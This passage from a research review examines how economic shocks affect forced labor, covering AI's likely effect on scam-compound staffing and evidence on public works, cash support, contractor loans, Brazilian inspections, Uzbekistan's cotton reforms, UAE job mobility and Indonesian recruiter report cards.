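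Some of these recruiters are captives themselves. Managers offered workers up to $2,000 for each new recruit and told one survivor that he could leave only if he found two people to replace him.

### What AI does to the demand for workers

AI could reduce the number of workers the compounds need. A group that can translate and send messages automatically might no longer have to hold hundreds of people who speak different languages. But if AI lets each captive defraud more people, captives also become more valuable to the group.

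Suppose a compound has 300 workers who each bring in $140,000 a year, for a total of $42 million. If AI doubles what each worker brings in, the operators can take in the same $42 million with 150 workers. They will want more than 300 only if they can take in more than $84 million, which depends on how many more people they can deceive and how much money they can launder.

OHCHR reports that scam groups use AI to write in many languages, find people to defraud, impersonate others and launder money, but that many scams still require direct contact between people. In 2024, UNODC observed that groups in the region preferred real people to deepfakes for some kinds of fraud because software for faking live video was not good enough. UNODC noted that the technology was improving, so this may no longer be true.

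Recruitment suggests that AI had not made language skills worthless by mid-2026. Koroleva reported that UNODC had found job advertisements linked to the industry for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and several other European languages. Recruiters would have little reason to look for Swedish speakers if software could do everything the gangs needed in Swedish. The gangs may want these speakers for phone or video calls and use software for more of the writing.

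Estimates of fraud losses are only weak evidence that each compound worker now brings in far more money. OHCHR cites an estimate that people in East and Southeast Asia lost $37 billion to online fraud in 2023. UNODC puts the 2025 losses at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion, while the usual estimate of the workforce is still about 300,000. But the 2025 figure also covers Australia and New Zealand, much of the fraud may have nothing to do with compounds, and the workforce estimate has barely been updated since 2024.

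The view that AI will help each forced worker target more people, rather than replace the workers, is still conjecture. *UN Warns Human Trafficking Networks Are Merging With AI*, an article by the advocacy group We Are Not For Sale, presents it as a possibility and gives no data on staffing. The opposite prediction, that AI will empty the compounds, is also conjecture. A third possibility is that the gangs will hold fewer people but treat them worse, through the labor demand effect.

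AI may also make recruitment easier, whatever happens to the number of workers. OHCHR cites UNODC findings that criminals are using AI to search social media for people who seem to have money problems or trouble at work. Someone who posts about being laid off could then hear from a recruiter within days, before their savings run out. Outsourcing firms, like the compounds, hire people with English and computer skills, so layoffs at these firms could leave many suitable people looking for work at once.

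## Income support, public work and credit as protection

People who lose their income may take dangerous jobs because they have nothing else to live on. Governments and charities have tried to prevent this with paid public work, cash, insurance and loans, but researchers have rarely measured whether such support keeps people out of forced labor. Most studies measure an earlier step, such as migration, or an only loosely related outcome, such as crime.

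### How support could help

Suppose a laid-off quarry worker's family needs $100 a month and has $300 in savings, enough for three months. If the government pays the family $60 a month, the savings last seven and a half months, which gives him more time to check a recruiter's claims or wait for a better offer.

Support can also spare a family an emergency loan. If a child needs a $200 operation, a father with health insurance may not have to borrow from a kiln owner who wants to be repaid in labor.

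Finally, support can improve the worker's outside option, though this depends on the type of support. He can take a public works job only if he turns the recruiter down, so the job directly raises the value of refusing. A cash grant may reach his family whichever he chooses, but it still makes refusing easier, because a family that can already eat is less desperate for another $60 than one with no food.

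A worker who gains better alternatives may face more threats and still end up better off. This happened in the earlier example based on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which the employer could not punish poor work. A study that counted only threats could therefore mistake a helpful program for a harmful one.

| Support | What researchers measured | How close this is to forced labor |
|---|---|---|
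| Community programs in India | Households in bonded labor | Very close |
| Loans to contractors in India | Late pay, long hours, threats and debts to the employer | Close, but late pay or long hours alone may not be forced labor |
| Public works in India | Seasonal migration, household debt | One step away |
| Rural pensions in Brazil | Migration after droughts | One step away |
| Cash grants in Ecuador | Child labor, later employment | Distant |
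| Unemployment insurance in Brazil | Prosecutions of laid-off men | Distant |

### Public works in India

India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid work a year, mostly on local construction projects. In 2016–17, the program employed members of 51 million households.

Imbert and Papp's *Costs and Benefits of Rural-Urban Migration* (2020) uses a survey of 70 villages near the borders between Rajasthan, Madhya Pradesh and Gujarat. About 80% of adults in all three states wanted public work in the summer of 2009, but officials in Rajasthan provided much more of it. The survey team matched each Rajasthan village with a similar one across the border, so differences in migration between the paired villages should mainly reflect how much public work was available.

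In the summer, the average adult in the Rajasthan villages spent eight more days on public works and seven fewer days away from home for work. Public works paid 35% less per day than migrants earned elsewhere. Travel costs and the risk of finding no work explain little of why people accepted the lower pay. Imbert and Papp think the main reasons are harsh conditions in the cities and perhaps a preference for living at home.

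Other differences between the states could also affect migration. But an earlier paper by Imbert and Papp, *Short-term Migration, Rural Workfare Programs and Urban Labor Markets* (2016), found that the gap in days away appeared only in the summer, when most of the public work was available. A permanent difference between the states would probably have produced a gap all year.

The program therefore helped people refuse hard jobs far from home, which is one of the main things protection against forced labor must do. However, most seasonal migrants are not in forced labor, and the trips people gave up may have been no more dangerous than the ones they still made.

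The program may also have shifted some of the risk to people in districts without it. In *Short-term Migration, Rural Public Works, and Urban Labor Markets* (2020), Imbert and Papp estimate that seasonal migration fell by 22% from districts with the program but rose by 5% from districts without it. With fewer migrants arriving, urban wages rose slightly, which may have attracted people from the districts without the program. If an abusive contractor who can no longer recruit in Rajasthan recruits someone from one of those districts instead, the number of victims stays the same.

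The program may have reduced debt as well. *The effect of the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act* (2022) compares rural households in districts that had the program for two years with those in districts that had it for one. Vulnerable households owed less where the program had run longer. But the government started with poorer districts, which also had fewer banks, so people there may have owed less because they could borrow less. The study also measures only the total amount owed, which would not change if a family replaced a landlord's loan with a safer bank loan of the same size.

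No study seems to have tested whether the program reduced bonded labor. The closest evidence comes from *Participatory statistics to measure prevalence in bonded labour hotspots in Uttar Pradesh* (Oosterhoff, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019), which found that bonded labor was less common where people reported being paid for more days of public work. This correlation could mean that public work keeps people out of bondage or that bonded workers are not free to take it, and Oosterhoff and colleagues do not claim to know which.

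### Community programs against bonded labor

The Freedom Fund, a charity that supports local anti-slavery groups, invested about $15.8 million in more than 40 Indian organizations over five years. These organizations worked with families in bonded labor at brick kilns, quarries and farms in the north, and mostly with girls and young women in cotton spinning mills in the south. They set up village committees to bargain with employers and push officials to act, started savings groups that people could borrow from instead of moneylenders, and helped people register for public works and other support.

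The Freedom Fund's *Unlocking what works* (2019) reports very large falls in bonded labor, based on before-and-after surveys of roughly 3,000 households in each region.

| Region | Households in bonded labor at the start | In 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh and Bihar | 56.2% (2015–16) | 11.6% |
| Tamil Nadu | 56.1% (2016) | 11.1% |

Changes this large cannot be due to chance. But neither survey covered villages outside the program, so nobody knows how much bonded labor would have fallen without it. If wages were rising or employers were changing their practices across the region, the measured decline would include those effects as well as the program's.

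Some people may also have become reluctant to say they were still in bondage, because the organizations that helped with the research had spent three years teaching villagers that bonded labor was illegal. The northern comparison also excludes two organizations that left the program. If those two had achieved less, the result is too favorable.

The figures for the two regions are almost identical, which is also odd given how different the industries are. This may be a coincidence, but it is worth checking whether the shared survey method influenced the results.

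Savings groups were not enough on their own. In the northern villages, the share of households in bonded labor that belonged to one rose from 35% at the start to 94% at the end. The groups may have deliberately enrolled bonded families, but membership had not yet freed them. Medical costs remained the most common reason for borrowing, and access to health services had not improved. A family that has just escaped one debt could need another emergency loan when someone falls ill, which is a good reason to include health insurance in such programs.

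An earlier evaluation by Harvard University did have comparison villages. The researchers surveyed 1,865 households in Uttar Pradesh in 2011 and 707 in 2015, in villages that had received all, part or little of a program run by one local organization. In villages with the full program, savings were 55% higher and wages had grown 31% faster. Households there were almost four times as likely to have the job card needed to apply for public works, according to a summary by the Freedom Fund (2016).

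These results support the idea that community groups can improve people's alternatives. But the organization did not choose at random where to complete its work, and it may have finished soonest in the villages already doing best. In addition, the results the Freedom Fund highlights are about savings, wages and services rather than bondage itself.

Bonded labor probably fell in many of the villages, and combining bargaining, savings and access to public work is a sensible response to what keeps people in debt. The programs may have caused most of the decline or only a little of it. A charity that cannot start everywhere at once could measure its program's effect by choosing at random which villages go first, then comparing them with the villages still waiting.

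### Cheap loans to contractors

The best-designed study of credit and forced labor gave loans to employers. Small contractors hire and manage most of the workers on Indian building sites. Builders often pay these contractors late, and the contractors may then pay their workers late. The Global Fund to End Modern Slavery's *Key Learnings from Project Saksham* (2025) says its earlier research had identified such contractors as a good way to reach workers at risk of forced labor.

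Sharma, Shah and Łuczywek (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Low-Cost Loans on Forced Labor*, tested whether contractors would treat workers better if they had more cash. They recruited 250 contractors in Delhi and Bengaluru and offered 180 of them, chosen at random, loans without collateral at 1.5% a month, compared with about 2.5% from moneylenders. All 250 received training in business and the ethical treatment of workers, so the trial measures only the added effect of the loans.

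Four to ten months after the loans, the researchers surveyed 1,543 workers. Those whose contractors had received the offer reported slightly worse conditions than the comparison group. Problems with wages were 0.09 standard deviations higher, and problems with working hours were 0.11 higher.

Few of the contractors had actually borrowed.

| Stage | Number of contractors |
|---|---|
| Received the offer | 180 |
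| Expressed interest | 92 |
| Completed an application | 61 |
| Got approval | 14 |
| Took out a loan | 13 |

The lender wanted documents showing that contractors had work lined up, but builders often gave the contractors only a few details on a piece of paper. Other applicants had no tax registration or proof of address. Some contractors did not apply because the lender would report any default to a credit bureau, and some may have worried about drawing tax officials' attention. Contractors who said they could already borrow elsewhere were more likely to get a loan, so the offer tended to miss those who most needed it.

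Only 7% of the contractors offered a loan took one, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding the Impact of Offering Loans on Labor Trafficking in India* attributes the limited effects to this low uptake. Low uptake explains why conditions did not improve, but it makes their deterioration harder to explain. For the loans alone to worsen average conditions by 0.1 standard deviations, conditions for the borrowers' workers would have had to worsen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is implausible for a small, cheap loan.

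The spending figures are just as puzzling. Contractors offered loans spent about 139,000 rupees a month more on materials and other non-labor costs than those who were not. The loans could have paid for only a small part of this, because the average credit limit was 105,000 rupees and few contractors had borrowed. More likely, the two groups differed by chance, for example in the size of their jobs. The comparison group had only 70 contractors, and about 40% of all contractors did not answer the final survey. The trial is fair evidence that offering these loans did not help workers, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

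Even if more contractors had borrowed, their workers may not have benefited much. The average credit line covered less than a fifth of a contractor's monthly wage bill, and borrowers usually had to repay within 90 days even though builders could still pay them late. A loan to an employer also does not improve a worker's alternatives to the job. If it lets the contractor take on bigger jobs, it may increase the pressure on workers to work longer hours (the labor demand effect).

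Some contractors may have used the opportunity better than others. Conditions improved by 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations for workers whose contractors had finished tenth grade, and workers whose contractors were not migrants also did better. But Sharma and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and they tested every characteristic they had recorded. There were also so few borrowers that the pattern is at most a reason to run another trial.

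The trial also provided little evidence about the most serious abuse, because only about 1% of workers reported restrictions on movement or threats of violence. Sharma and colleagues knew of only one other causal study of an attempt to reduce forced labor among adults. It took place at brick kilns in Bangladesh and found less child labor but no effect on adults.

### Pensions, unemployment insurance and grants

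Support that goes straight to families has had more encouraging results, but the outcomes are further from forced labor.

The master's thesis *Internal migration and economic shocks* (Olivieri, 2020) studied 920 municipalities in Brazil's dry northeast between 1975 and 2010. A drought raised the number of people leaving by 6–7% in the same year. In 1991, the government doubled the pension for rural workers to the full minimum wage and extended it to men over 60 and women over 55. The estimated share of residents who qualified rose from about 1% to 6%.

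Extreme droughts had less effect on migration where more people qualified. Each additional percentage point of eligible residents reduced the increase in departures the year after a drought by about 2.5 percentage points. In a municipality where about two-thirds of people live in the countryside, raising the eligible share from 1% to 6% would shrink the increase from about 14% to about 1%.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a pension, and the estimate is imprecise (significant only at the 10% level). There was no clear effect for less severe droughts. Droughts also mostly stopped causing migration after the 1980s, when Brazil was introducing other support too. Still, a grandmother's pension could plausibly feed a family through a drought. It also has the advantage of arriving every month without anyone having to prove that a disaster has occurred.

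Access to banks did not have the same effect. Olivieri found no clear difference in migration between municipalities with more bank branches and those with fewer. In northern India, Oosterhoff and colleagues found no significant relationship between having a bank account and being in bonded labor. The studies of Tanzania and Medellín found more benefit from finance, perhaps because a branch or an account helps only people the bank will lend to.

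The clearest evidence on how long income support protects people comes from unemployment insurance. Britto and colleagues compared laid-off Brazilian men who narrowly qualified for it with others who narrowly missed out, and found that it prevented the rise in crime after job loss only while the payments lasted. Men who turn to crime when their payments stop might also be more willing to accept a suspicious job, so the insurance seems to have only postponed their desperation.

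Cash grants can reduce the need for children to work. Antón, Intriago and Ponce (2025), in *Do conditional cash transfers in childhood increase economic resilience in adulthood?*, cite two earlier studies that found this effect for Ecuador's grant to poor families with children. But as the Tanzanian evidence showed, most child labor takes place within the family, without outside coercion.

Antón and colleagues then tested whether the grant had lasting benefits. They compared people whose families had been just above or just below the poverty cutoff in 2008–09. During the pandemic, about 12 years later, the two groups were equally likely to keep a formal job. People who had grown up in the countryside did better for about a year if their families had qualified. But for most people, the childhood grant did not protect their jobs during the pandemic, so they would still have needed help then.

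### Could cash pay for a dangerous journey?

The poorest people often cannot afford to migrate, so giving them money could enable some of them to migrate for risky jobs.

There is some evidence that cash increases migration. Imbert and Papp cite a study by Angelucci, which found that a cash transfer in Mexico increased migration to the United States because it helped people pay for the journey. Olivieri cites research by Bazzi from rural Indonesia, where good rains increased migration among poorer landholders but reduced it among richer ones. Olivieri also found that more people left municipalities with more eligible pensioners, even in years without a drought. Pensions may have paid for some of these journeys, but the causation could run the other way, since places that young people leave end up with a larger share of old people.

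More migration does not necessarily lead to more forced labor, because the risk also depends on how people pay for the journey. The migrant in the earlier example owed $2,000, and his debt kept growing because he could pay the lender only $40 a month. If a grant had covered half the cost of going, he would have owed $1,000, with interest of $30 a month, and the same payments would have cleared the debt in just under four years.

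A grant can therefore lead more people to migrate while making each journey safer. If it increased migration by 20%, the number of victims would still fall as long as each migrant's risk fell by more than about 17%. Nobody seems to have measured both effects, so the objection could be right in some places. It is most convincing where deception is the main danger, because a man tricked into going to a scam compound is just as trapped if he paid his own fare as if he borrowed the money.

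Public works avoid the problem because people have to stay near home to earn the money, but they may also pass up good jobs elsewhere. Imbert and Papp conclude that India's program reduced household income, since migrants gave up higher earnings in the city. Some families may happily accept less income to stay home, but a government that uses public works to help people refuse bad jobs should be careful not to keep them from better work.

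### Speed, coverage and duration

Support only helps if it arrives before a family has accepted a loan or a job it cannot get out of. Under India's law, officials had to provide work within 15 days or pay an unemployment allowance. In practice, work often depended on the season. In the villages Imbert and Papp studied, 75% of adults wanted public work in the winter, but the average adult got about one day of it. Local governments tended to avoid competing with farmers for workers, and some officials did nothing when people wanted work.

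Ecuador acted faster during the pandemic. It began its national lockdown in mid-March 2020, and by the end of May it had delivered three emergency payments, worth $240 in total, to about 400,000 poor households that existing programs did not cover. Even this may be too slow for someone who has no savings and is being pressed by a recruiter to answer within days.

Coverage is a harder problem, because the people most at risk are often missing from official records. Unemployment insurance usually covers only formal workers, and 63.5% of Ecuador's workers had informal jobs just before the pandemic. A government can use a list of poor households instead, but such lists go out of date. Ecuador planned to renew its poverty census about every five years. A family that lost its income between censuses could still be listed as too well off to qualify, unless it asked for a new assessment or an official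 happened to visit.

Migrants can be eligible for support and still be unable to use it. India's public work program offered jobs only in the village where a household had registered. A bricklayer who lost his job in Delhi would have had to pay to travel home before he could apply, and he might have had to borrow the fare from the contractor he wanted to leave. Even at home, he might not have found work. In 2009–10, 45% of Indian households wanted work under the program and only 25% got any. Those that did worked an average of 38 of the promised 100 days.

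How long support should last depends on the shock. A farmer may need help only until the next harvest, so a seasonal program could be enough. A miner whose mine has closed for good may need it until he finds or trains for another occupation. If the payments stop after a few months, he faces the same recruiters as before, and by then he may have spent his savings and sold anything he could have used as collateral.

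## Labor inspection, recruitment rules and the right to change employer

Income support makes it easier for people to refuse a dangerous job. Governments can also make jobs less dangerous by punishing employers who use force, regulating recruiters and allowing workers to leave. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, inspections and penalties make coercion less profitable for employers, and the right to change employer gives workers a better alternative to their current job.

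Governments can put these measures in place before anyone loses a job, but the measures could still fail in a crisis if budget cuts reduce inspections or if no other employer is hiring. The World Bank and IOM found that GDP shocks do less damage where the rule of law is strong, which is encouraging, but the finding rests on comparisons between very different countries. Hardly anyone has tested a specific measure during an economic shock, and the closest thing to a test is Uzbekistan's 2020 cotton harvest.

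### Inspection and rescue in Brazil

Three men took a job clearing forest on a farm in São Félix do Xingu, in the Brazilian Amazon. They faced threats, had no drinking water and slept in a pigsty with the animals until they were rescued in June 2025 (Brasil de Fato, 2026).

Brazil has had mobile inspection teams for such cases since 1995. *Land invasions and contemporary slavery* (Cepaluni, Civitarese and Dorsch, 2026) describes how the teams work. Organizations such as the Pastoral Land Commission, a church group, pass on reports of abuse. Officials decide which reports to pursue, considering how recent they are, how many workers are involved and whether there are armed guards. Labor inspectors then visit the site with labor prosecutors and federal police.

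If the inspectors find abuse, they end the workers' contracts, secure a financial settlement and help the workers get unemployment insurance and job training. The workers leave with some money, unlike many survivors of scam compounds, who go home in debt. The money should make the workers less likely to accept another dangerous job, although unemployment insurance runs out.

Since 2003, the government has also published a "dirty list" of offending employers, who can lose public funding. In 2005, businesses began to join a national pact against slave labor. By 2010 it had more than 130 corporate members, which represented over 20% of Brazil's GDP. Offenders can go to prison for two to eight years, but *Typologies of Forced Labor Exploitation in Brazil* (Hickman, 2021) reports that prosecutions for forced labor are rare and convictions even rarer.

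Cepaluni and colleagues use a simple model to show when inspections deter a landowner. Suppose a farm produces crops worth $100,000 a year, and coercion would save the owner $20,000 in wages. In the model, an owner who is caught loses the whole year's revenue, so coercion pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. In practice, inspectors carried out anti-slavery operations in a given municipality in only 1.6% of years. The risk is much higher for a farm that someone has reported, but it is probably low for most farms.

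It is unclear how much the system has reduced forced labor. The number of rescues is a poor guide, because it also depends on how hard inspectors look. Unlike the ILO's definition of forced labor, Brazil's definition of slave labor includes degrading conditions and exhausting hours, so some rescued workers may not have faced any threat. No study seems to have tested whether the teams, the list or the support for rescued workers protects people during a recession.

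### Less slavery or less detection?

Cepaluni and colleagues studied a different source of pressure on landowners, Brazil's Landless Workers' Movement (MST), which occupies farmland to push the government to redistribute it. Under the constitution, landowners must respect labor law or risk losing their land, so a farm that uses forced labor is an attractive target. An occupation also gives coerced workers somewhere nearby to escape to. At one farm in Pará, the occupiers held just 1% of the land and often had contact with the workers.

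The study covers 5,424 municipalities from 1995 to 2013, when inspectors rescued 43,067 workers and activists carried out 8,388 land invasions. It uses municipality and year fixed effects to test whether inspectors rescued fewer workers in years with more invasions.

According to the abstract, each invasion reduced the number of enslaved workers by 15–20%. This appears to be a slip, because the main regressions show a reduction of 0.15 to 0.20 workers, not 15–20%.

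| Method | Effect of one invasion on the number of rescued workers |
|---|---|
| Main regressions | 0.15 to 0.20 fewer, or 35–46% of the average of 0.43 per municipality and year |
| Poisson model, which estimates a percentage change | About 13% fewer (95% range: 3% to 22%) |
| Invasions predicted from rainfall | 3.4 to 5.2 fewer |

The Poisson estimate is the easiest to interpret because it uses only the 561 municipalities where the number of rescues varied. The main regressions also include thousands of places where inspectors never rescued anyone.

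Rescues could fall because fewer people were in forced labor or because inspectors found fewer of them. Cepaluni and colleagues checked whether invasions changed the chance of an inspection and found no significant effect. They conclude that invasions reduced slavery itself, mostly by giving workers a chance to escape.

This check is useful, but it would have to be very precise to settle the question. In a year when inspectors visited a municipality, they rescued an average of about 27 workers there. Lowering the chance of an inspection by just 0.6 percentage points after an invasion would alone mean about 0.16 fewer rescues, as much as the lower estimate in the main regressions.

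Inspectors could also visit just as often but find less. Cepaluni and colleagues note that landowners who ask a court to remove occupiers often make forced labor on their land less visible, or stop using it for a while. Hiding the workers reduces detection but not forced labor, and stopping only until the court rules brings a temporary benefit. The study finds a link only between invasions and rescues in the same year. Invasions in the previous three years had no significant effect, so there is little sign of lasting deterrence.

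The rainfall estimates are meant to rule out other causes of both invasions and rescues. Weather affects how hard it is for activists to organize an invasion, and landowners cannot control it. But weather also affects how many workers a farm needs and how badly people need work. Droughts in Brazil's northeast have driven people to leave, and the northeast is the only region where the link between invasions and rescues is statistically significant. The rainfall estimates also seem implausibly large, at least 17 times those from the main regressions.

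Cepaluni and colleagues call their results "strong correlational evidence", which seems a little generous because concealment is hard to rule out. They used rainfall only to predict invasions, so the study does not show whether invasions protect workers when a harvest fails.

### Uzbekistan's cotton harvest

Uzbekistan's government used to force 1 to 2 million people a year to pick cotton, including schoolchildren, teachers and other public employees, according to *Is Cotton Back in Fashion in Uzbekistan?* (Pannier, 2026). An international campaign began calling for a boycott of Uzbek cotton in 2009, and reforms came after Shavkat Mirziyoyev became president in 2016.

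The ILO monitored the harvest under an agreement with the World Bank. Its *2020 third-party monitoring of child labour and forced labour* (2021) shows that coercion fell as pay rose, though the pay figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Harvest | Share of pickers coerced | Pay per kilogram, in Uzbek soums |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | 450–700 |
| 2018 | 7% | 700–1,300 |
| 2019 | 6% | 800–1,400 |
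| 2020 | 4% | 1,000–1,500 |

The 2020 figure of 4% comes from a telephone survey of 8,000 people. Only 1,031 of them had picked cotton, so it represents about 41 people. The true share could easily have been 3% or 5%, but the fall from 13% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The number of pickers also fell, from about 3.4 million in 2015 to less than 2 million in 2020, so the number of people coerced fell faster than the share.

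The ILO counted people who feared a penalty even if nobody had threatened them directly. It also counted replacement pickers, who had agreed to the work but were standing in for someone who had probably come under pressure.

Several reforms happened at about the same time. The government stopped recruiting students, teachers, nurses and doctors, and raised fines for forced labor tenfold before the 2019 harvest. In 2020, it made repeat offenses a crime. During that year's harvest, labor inspectors visited 3,048 farms and businesses, confirmed 46 cases of forced labor and punished 41 people, including district governors. The head of an electricity company who had made staff pick cotton paid a fine of about $1,115, roughly what seven pickers together earned in the season. Criminal cases failed because alleged victims and witnesses changed their testimony.

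The 4% of pickers amounted to nearly 80,000 people, so the inspectors probably reached only a small share of them, even if each case involved dozens of workers. Higher pay and new orders from the country's leaders probably did more to reduce forced labor. A government can end much of its own forced labor by telling officials to stop, but it has to find private employers who coerce workers before it can stop them. Uzbekistan's success is therefore only a partial guide for countries where private employers are responsible for most forced labor.

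### A harvest during a loss of income

The pandemic reduced the income of many Uzbek families that relied on relatives working abroad. In April 2020, half as many households received money from abroad as a year earlier. Among Uzbeks still abroad, the share with work fell from 88% to about 73% that year. Many migrants came home, and the ILO thinks this probably increased the number of people willing to pick cotton. About 60% of pickers said the harvest was their only source of cash that year.

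Forced labor fell from 6% to 4% during this shock. The reforms may have continued to work, but officials also had less need to force anyone when so many people wanted the money. Domar would have predicted this. A loss of income can reduce forced labor where employers use force mainly because they cannot find enough volunteers. The volunteers may not have been better off than in 2019.

The pandemic cannot explain most of the improvement between 2017 and 2020, since seven of the nine percentage points came before it. The share of pickers who faced coercion then fell to about 1% in 2021. According to the Uzbek news site Kun.uz, 0.47% of respondents that year reported direct or perceived threats from neighborhood officials over social benefits, and 0.12% reported threats from employers over their jobs or wages.

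The threats over benefits show a risk to avoid when designing income support. A local official who can take away a family's benefits has a penalty to threaten them with, and a mass layoff would leave more families dependent on such officials. Clear rules on who qualifies and a way to appeal would make these threats less credible.

### Uzbekistan since 2021

The problem in Uzbekistan now more closely resembles those in Thailand and nineteenth-century Britain, where employers put more pressure on workers when labor was scarce. The 2024 cotton harvest had too few pickers, according to The Diplomat's *Pickers and Clusters* (2025). In 2025, other seasonal jobs paid more, and many farmers could not afford to match them. Local officials still had to meet daily harvest targets, and some sent public employees to the fields, according to *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through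 Mechanization?* (2026), by the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights. Managers told some bank staff to pick cotton at weekends or pay someone else to go.

Thirty-two library employees in Bukhara picked about 1,500 kilograms of cotton in a day. They signed a statement saying they had gone voluntarily, but the labor inspectorate still held their manager liable for coercion. A teacher quoted in *Forced Labor In Central Asian Cotton Fields Disrupts Schools, Hospitals* (2025) had orders to tell anyone who asked that the work was voluntary. Surveys could underestimate forced labor if many pickers receive such orders.

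These seem to be isolated cases, not a return to the old system. Human Rights Watch (2026) accepts that the government has ended state-imposed forced labor of cotton pickers, but farmers still have to grow set amounts of cotton and wheat. Human Rights Watch and Uzbek Forum for Human Rights interviewed 75 farmers and concluded that their conditions create a risk of forced labor, but did not determine whether any of them were in forced labor. Uzbek Forum's *I'll Take Not Just Your Land, but Your Life* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Uzbek media published a recording of a district governor threatening to seize farmers' land for disobeying instructions.

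Silk production is more clearly coercive. The Uzbek Forum for Human Rights drew on 85 interviews with farmers, home producers and company representatives for *State-Imposed Forced Labor and Exploitation in Uzbekistan's Silk Sector* (2026). Farmers said officials had made them sign contracts, some of them blank, to produce silkworm cocoons and had threatened to end their land leases if they refused. Some received no pay. The government ended large-scale forced cotton picking but kept the production targets that had encouraged it, and officials use similar targets for silk.

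Uzbekistan gathered about 5 million tons of cotton in 2026, its largest harvest since independence. There does not yet seem to be an estimate of how many pickers officials coerced. The government planned to harvest 85% of the crop by machine, which would remove most of the need for forced pickers. Mechanization would also take seasonal work from people who may have no other source of cash.

### The right to change employer

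Many migrants cannot legally leave a bad employer for a better one because their visas tie them to a single company. In the United Arab Emirates, where migrants make up 96% of the private workforce, a worker used to need a "no-objection certificate" from the old employer to take a new job, even after a contract had ended. Workers without one had to renew their contracts or leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged for the certificate.

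In January 2011, the government abolished this requirement for workers whose contracts had expired. *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2015) studied the effects using monthly pay records for 427,265 workers, matched to government data on contracts. Standard contracts lasted exactly three years, so a worker who signed in November 2007 still needed permission to move when the contract ended, while one who signed in February 2008 did not. Because workers had signed years before the reform, they could not have timed their contracts to benefit from it.

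After the reform, real earnings rose by more than 10% for workers whose contracts ended. Their monthly chance of leaving the country at the end of a contract fell by about 4 percentage points. The share who moved to another employer each month more than doubled but stayed below 1%. Most workers benefited without changing jobs, because employers had to pay more to keep them. Naidu and colleagues estimate that companies had been paying these workers about 56% of the value of what they produced, and that this share rose to as much as 73%.

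New migrants did worse. Companies hired fewer of them and paid them less at first, partly because they kept more of their existing staff. The published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), reports the same pattern. New arrivals are also the workers most likely to have a recent recruitment debt, and even a small pay cut can stop them from paying it down.

The study measures pay and mobility, not threats or confiscated passports, so it cannot show how much forced labor fell. It also leaves out domestic workers, who came under a different ministry and can be especially easy to isolate. Workers in the middle of a contract still needed permission to change employer without first leaving the country. Someone whose employer became abusive in the first month might have had to wait years to use the new right.

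Naidu and colleagues did not test whether the reform helped during a downturn. The right to change employer helps less when few companies are hiring, so it would probably do little for migrants if a whole industry laid people off at once. It should be more useful in a labor shortage, when other employers want workers and an abusive one has the strongest reason to hold on to them. Fewer openings for new migrants would also hurt people who lost their jobs at home and hoped to work abroad.

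### Information about recruiters

Workers can also avoid abuse by choosing a better recruiter, if they can tell which ones are good. In Indonesia, Samuel Bazzi, Lisa Cameron, Simone Schaner and Firman Witoelar ran a randomized trial in 400 villages that send many women abroad. J-PAL's *Empowering Female Migrant Workers to Access Quality Overseas Placement Services in Indonesia* summarizes the results. (J-PAL is a research network that tests anti-poverty programs.)

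The researchers asked women who had recently returned from abroad about their recruitment agencies and turned the answers into report cards with smiley faces. Some villages received the report cards, some a comic book about choosing a good agency, and some both. All three groups also received a graphic showing what migrants could gain from using a better agency. A fourth group received nothing. The meetings reached 28,170 women.

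None of the packages significantly changed migration compared with the villages that received nothing. But where women had the comic book, adding the report cards reduced migration by 4.8 percentage points after four years, or about 13% of the rate in the comparison villages. Almost all of the reduction was in migration through agencies that were not on the cards. The women were just as interested in migrating as before, so the researchers think some were waiting for a better agency.

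Women who did go abroad spent two more weeks in pre-departure training if they had received the report cards as well as the comic book. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to sign a contract and 8 points more likely to get a day off. Their pay did not change. Some of these improvements could have come from changes in who migrated, for example if the women most likely to end up in bad jobs stayed home, but the researchers consider this unlikely.

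These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern job quality rather than forced labor. They also don't show that training itself protects migrants, because the researchers did not assign it at random. The agencies that provided more training may simply have found better employers. Nimkar and Schweers had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the official briefings in the Philippines helped.

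The trial did not test what women do after a sudden loss of income. If report cards work by persuading women to wait for a better offer, they may be less helpful to someone who needs money next week, so it would be worth testing them together with temporary income support.

The evidence for general awareness campaigns is weaker, and they would probably change little in places like the Ethiopian and Philippine communities where many people already knew the risks. Warnings may be more useful against a new danger, such as scam compounds, which most survivors in OHCHR's survey had not known about.

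Less specific information can also work. The Indonesian comic book did not rate any agencies, but it improved women's preparation and their jobs abroad by about 0.1 standard deviations each. The effect is small, but it suggests that advice on how to choose a recruiter can help people who would ignore a general warning about migration.

### Fee bans and bans on migration

Many governments forbid recruiters to charge workers, so that migrants do not start a job in debt. These bans are hard to enforce across borders. The UAE bans employers and their contractors from charging recruitment fees, but Naidu and colleagues could not tell whether anyone enforced the ban. *Unraveling the Market Structure Behind International Migration*, from Columbia University's CDEP research center, reports that workers still arrive with debts from paying brokers. It preliminarily estimates that brokers take 25% of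 what a migrant earns in two years, or six months' pay.

A ban in the destination country may not reach a broker in the worker's home village. In August 2020 Uzbekistan, a country of origin, barred private agencies from charging people for jobs abroad and required employers to pay instead. Its authorities took action against 22 agency representatives that year for breaking the rules on recruitment abroad. This suggests some enforcement, but it doesn't show whether workers paid less or had fewer debts.

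No study seems to have measured whether banning recruitment fees for workers reduces forced labor, either in normal times or during an economic shock. The case for a ban is still fairly strong, because a worker who owes nothing can more easily leave a bad job. But employers who pay the fees instead may deduct them from wages, and brokers may demand unofficial payments. Job losses would make these payments harder to prevent, because more people would be competing for each job abroad and willing to pay for one.

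A more serious flaw of migration bans is that they may lead people to migrate without proper documents or contracts. In 2015, Indonesia banned women from going to work in 21 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, where many had suffered abuse. Fewer people migrated through official agencies after the ban and other new regulations, but J-PAL warns that more women may have gone without proper documents or contracts. Nobody knows how many did, and if the number was small, the ban could still have prevented more abuse than it caused.

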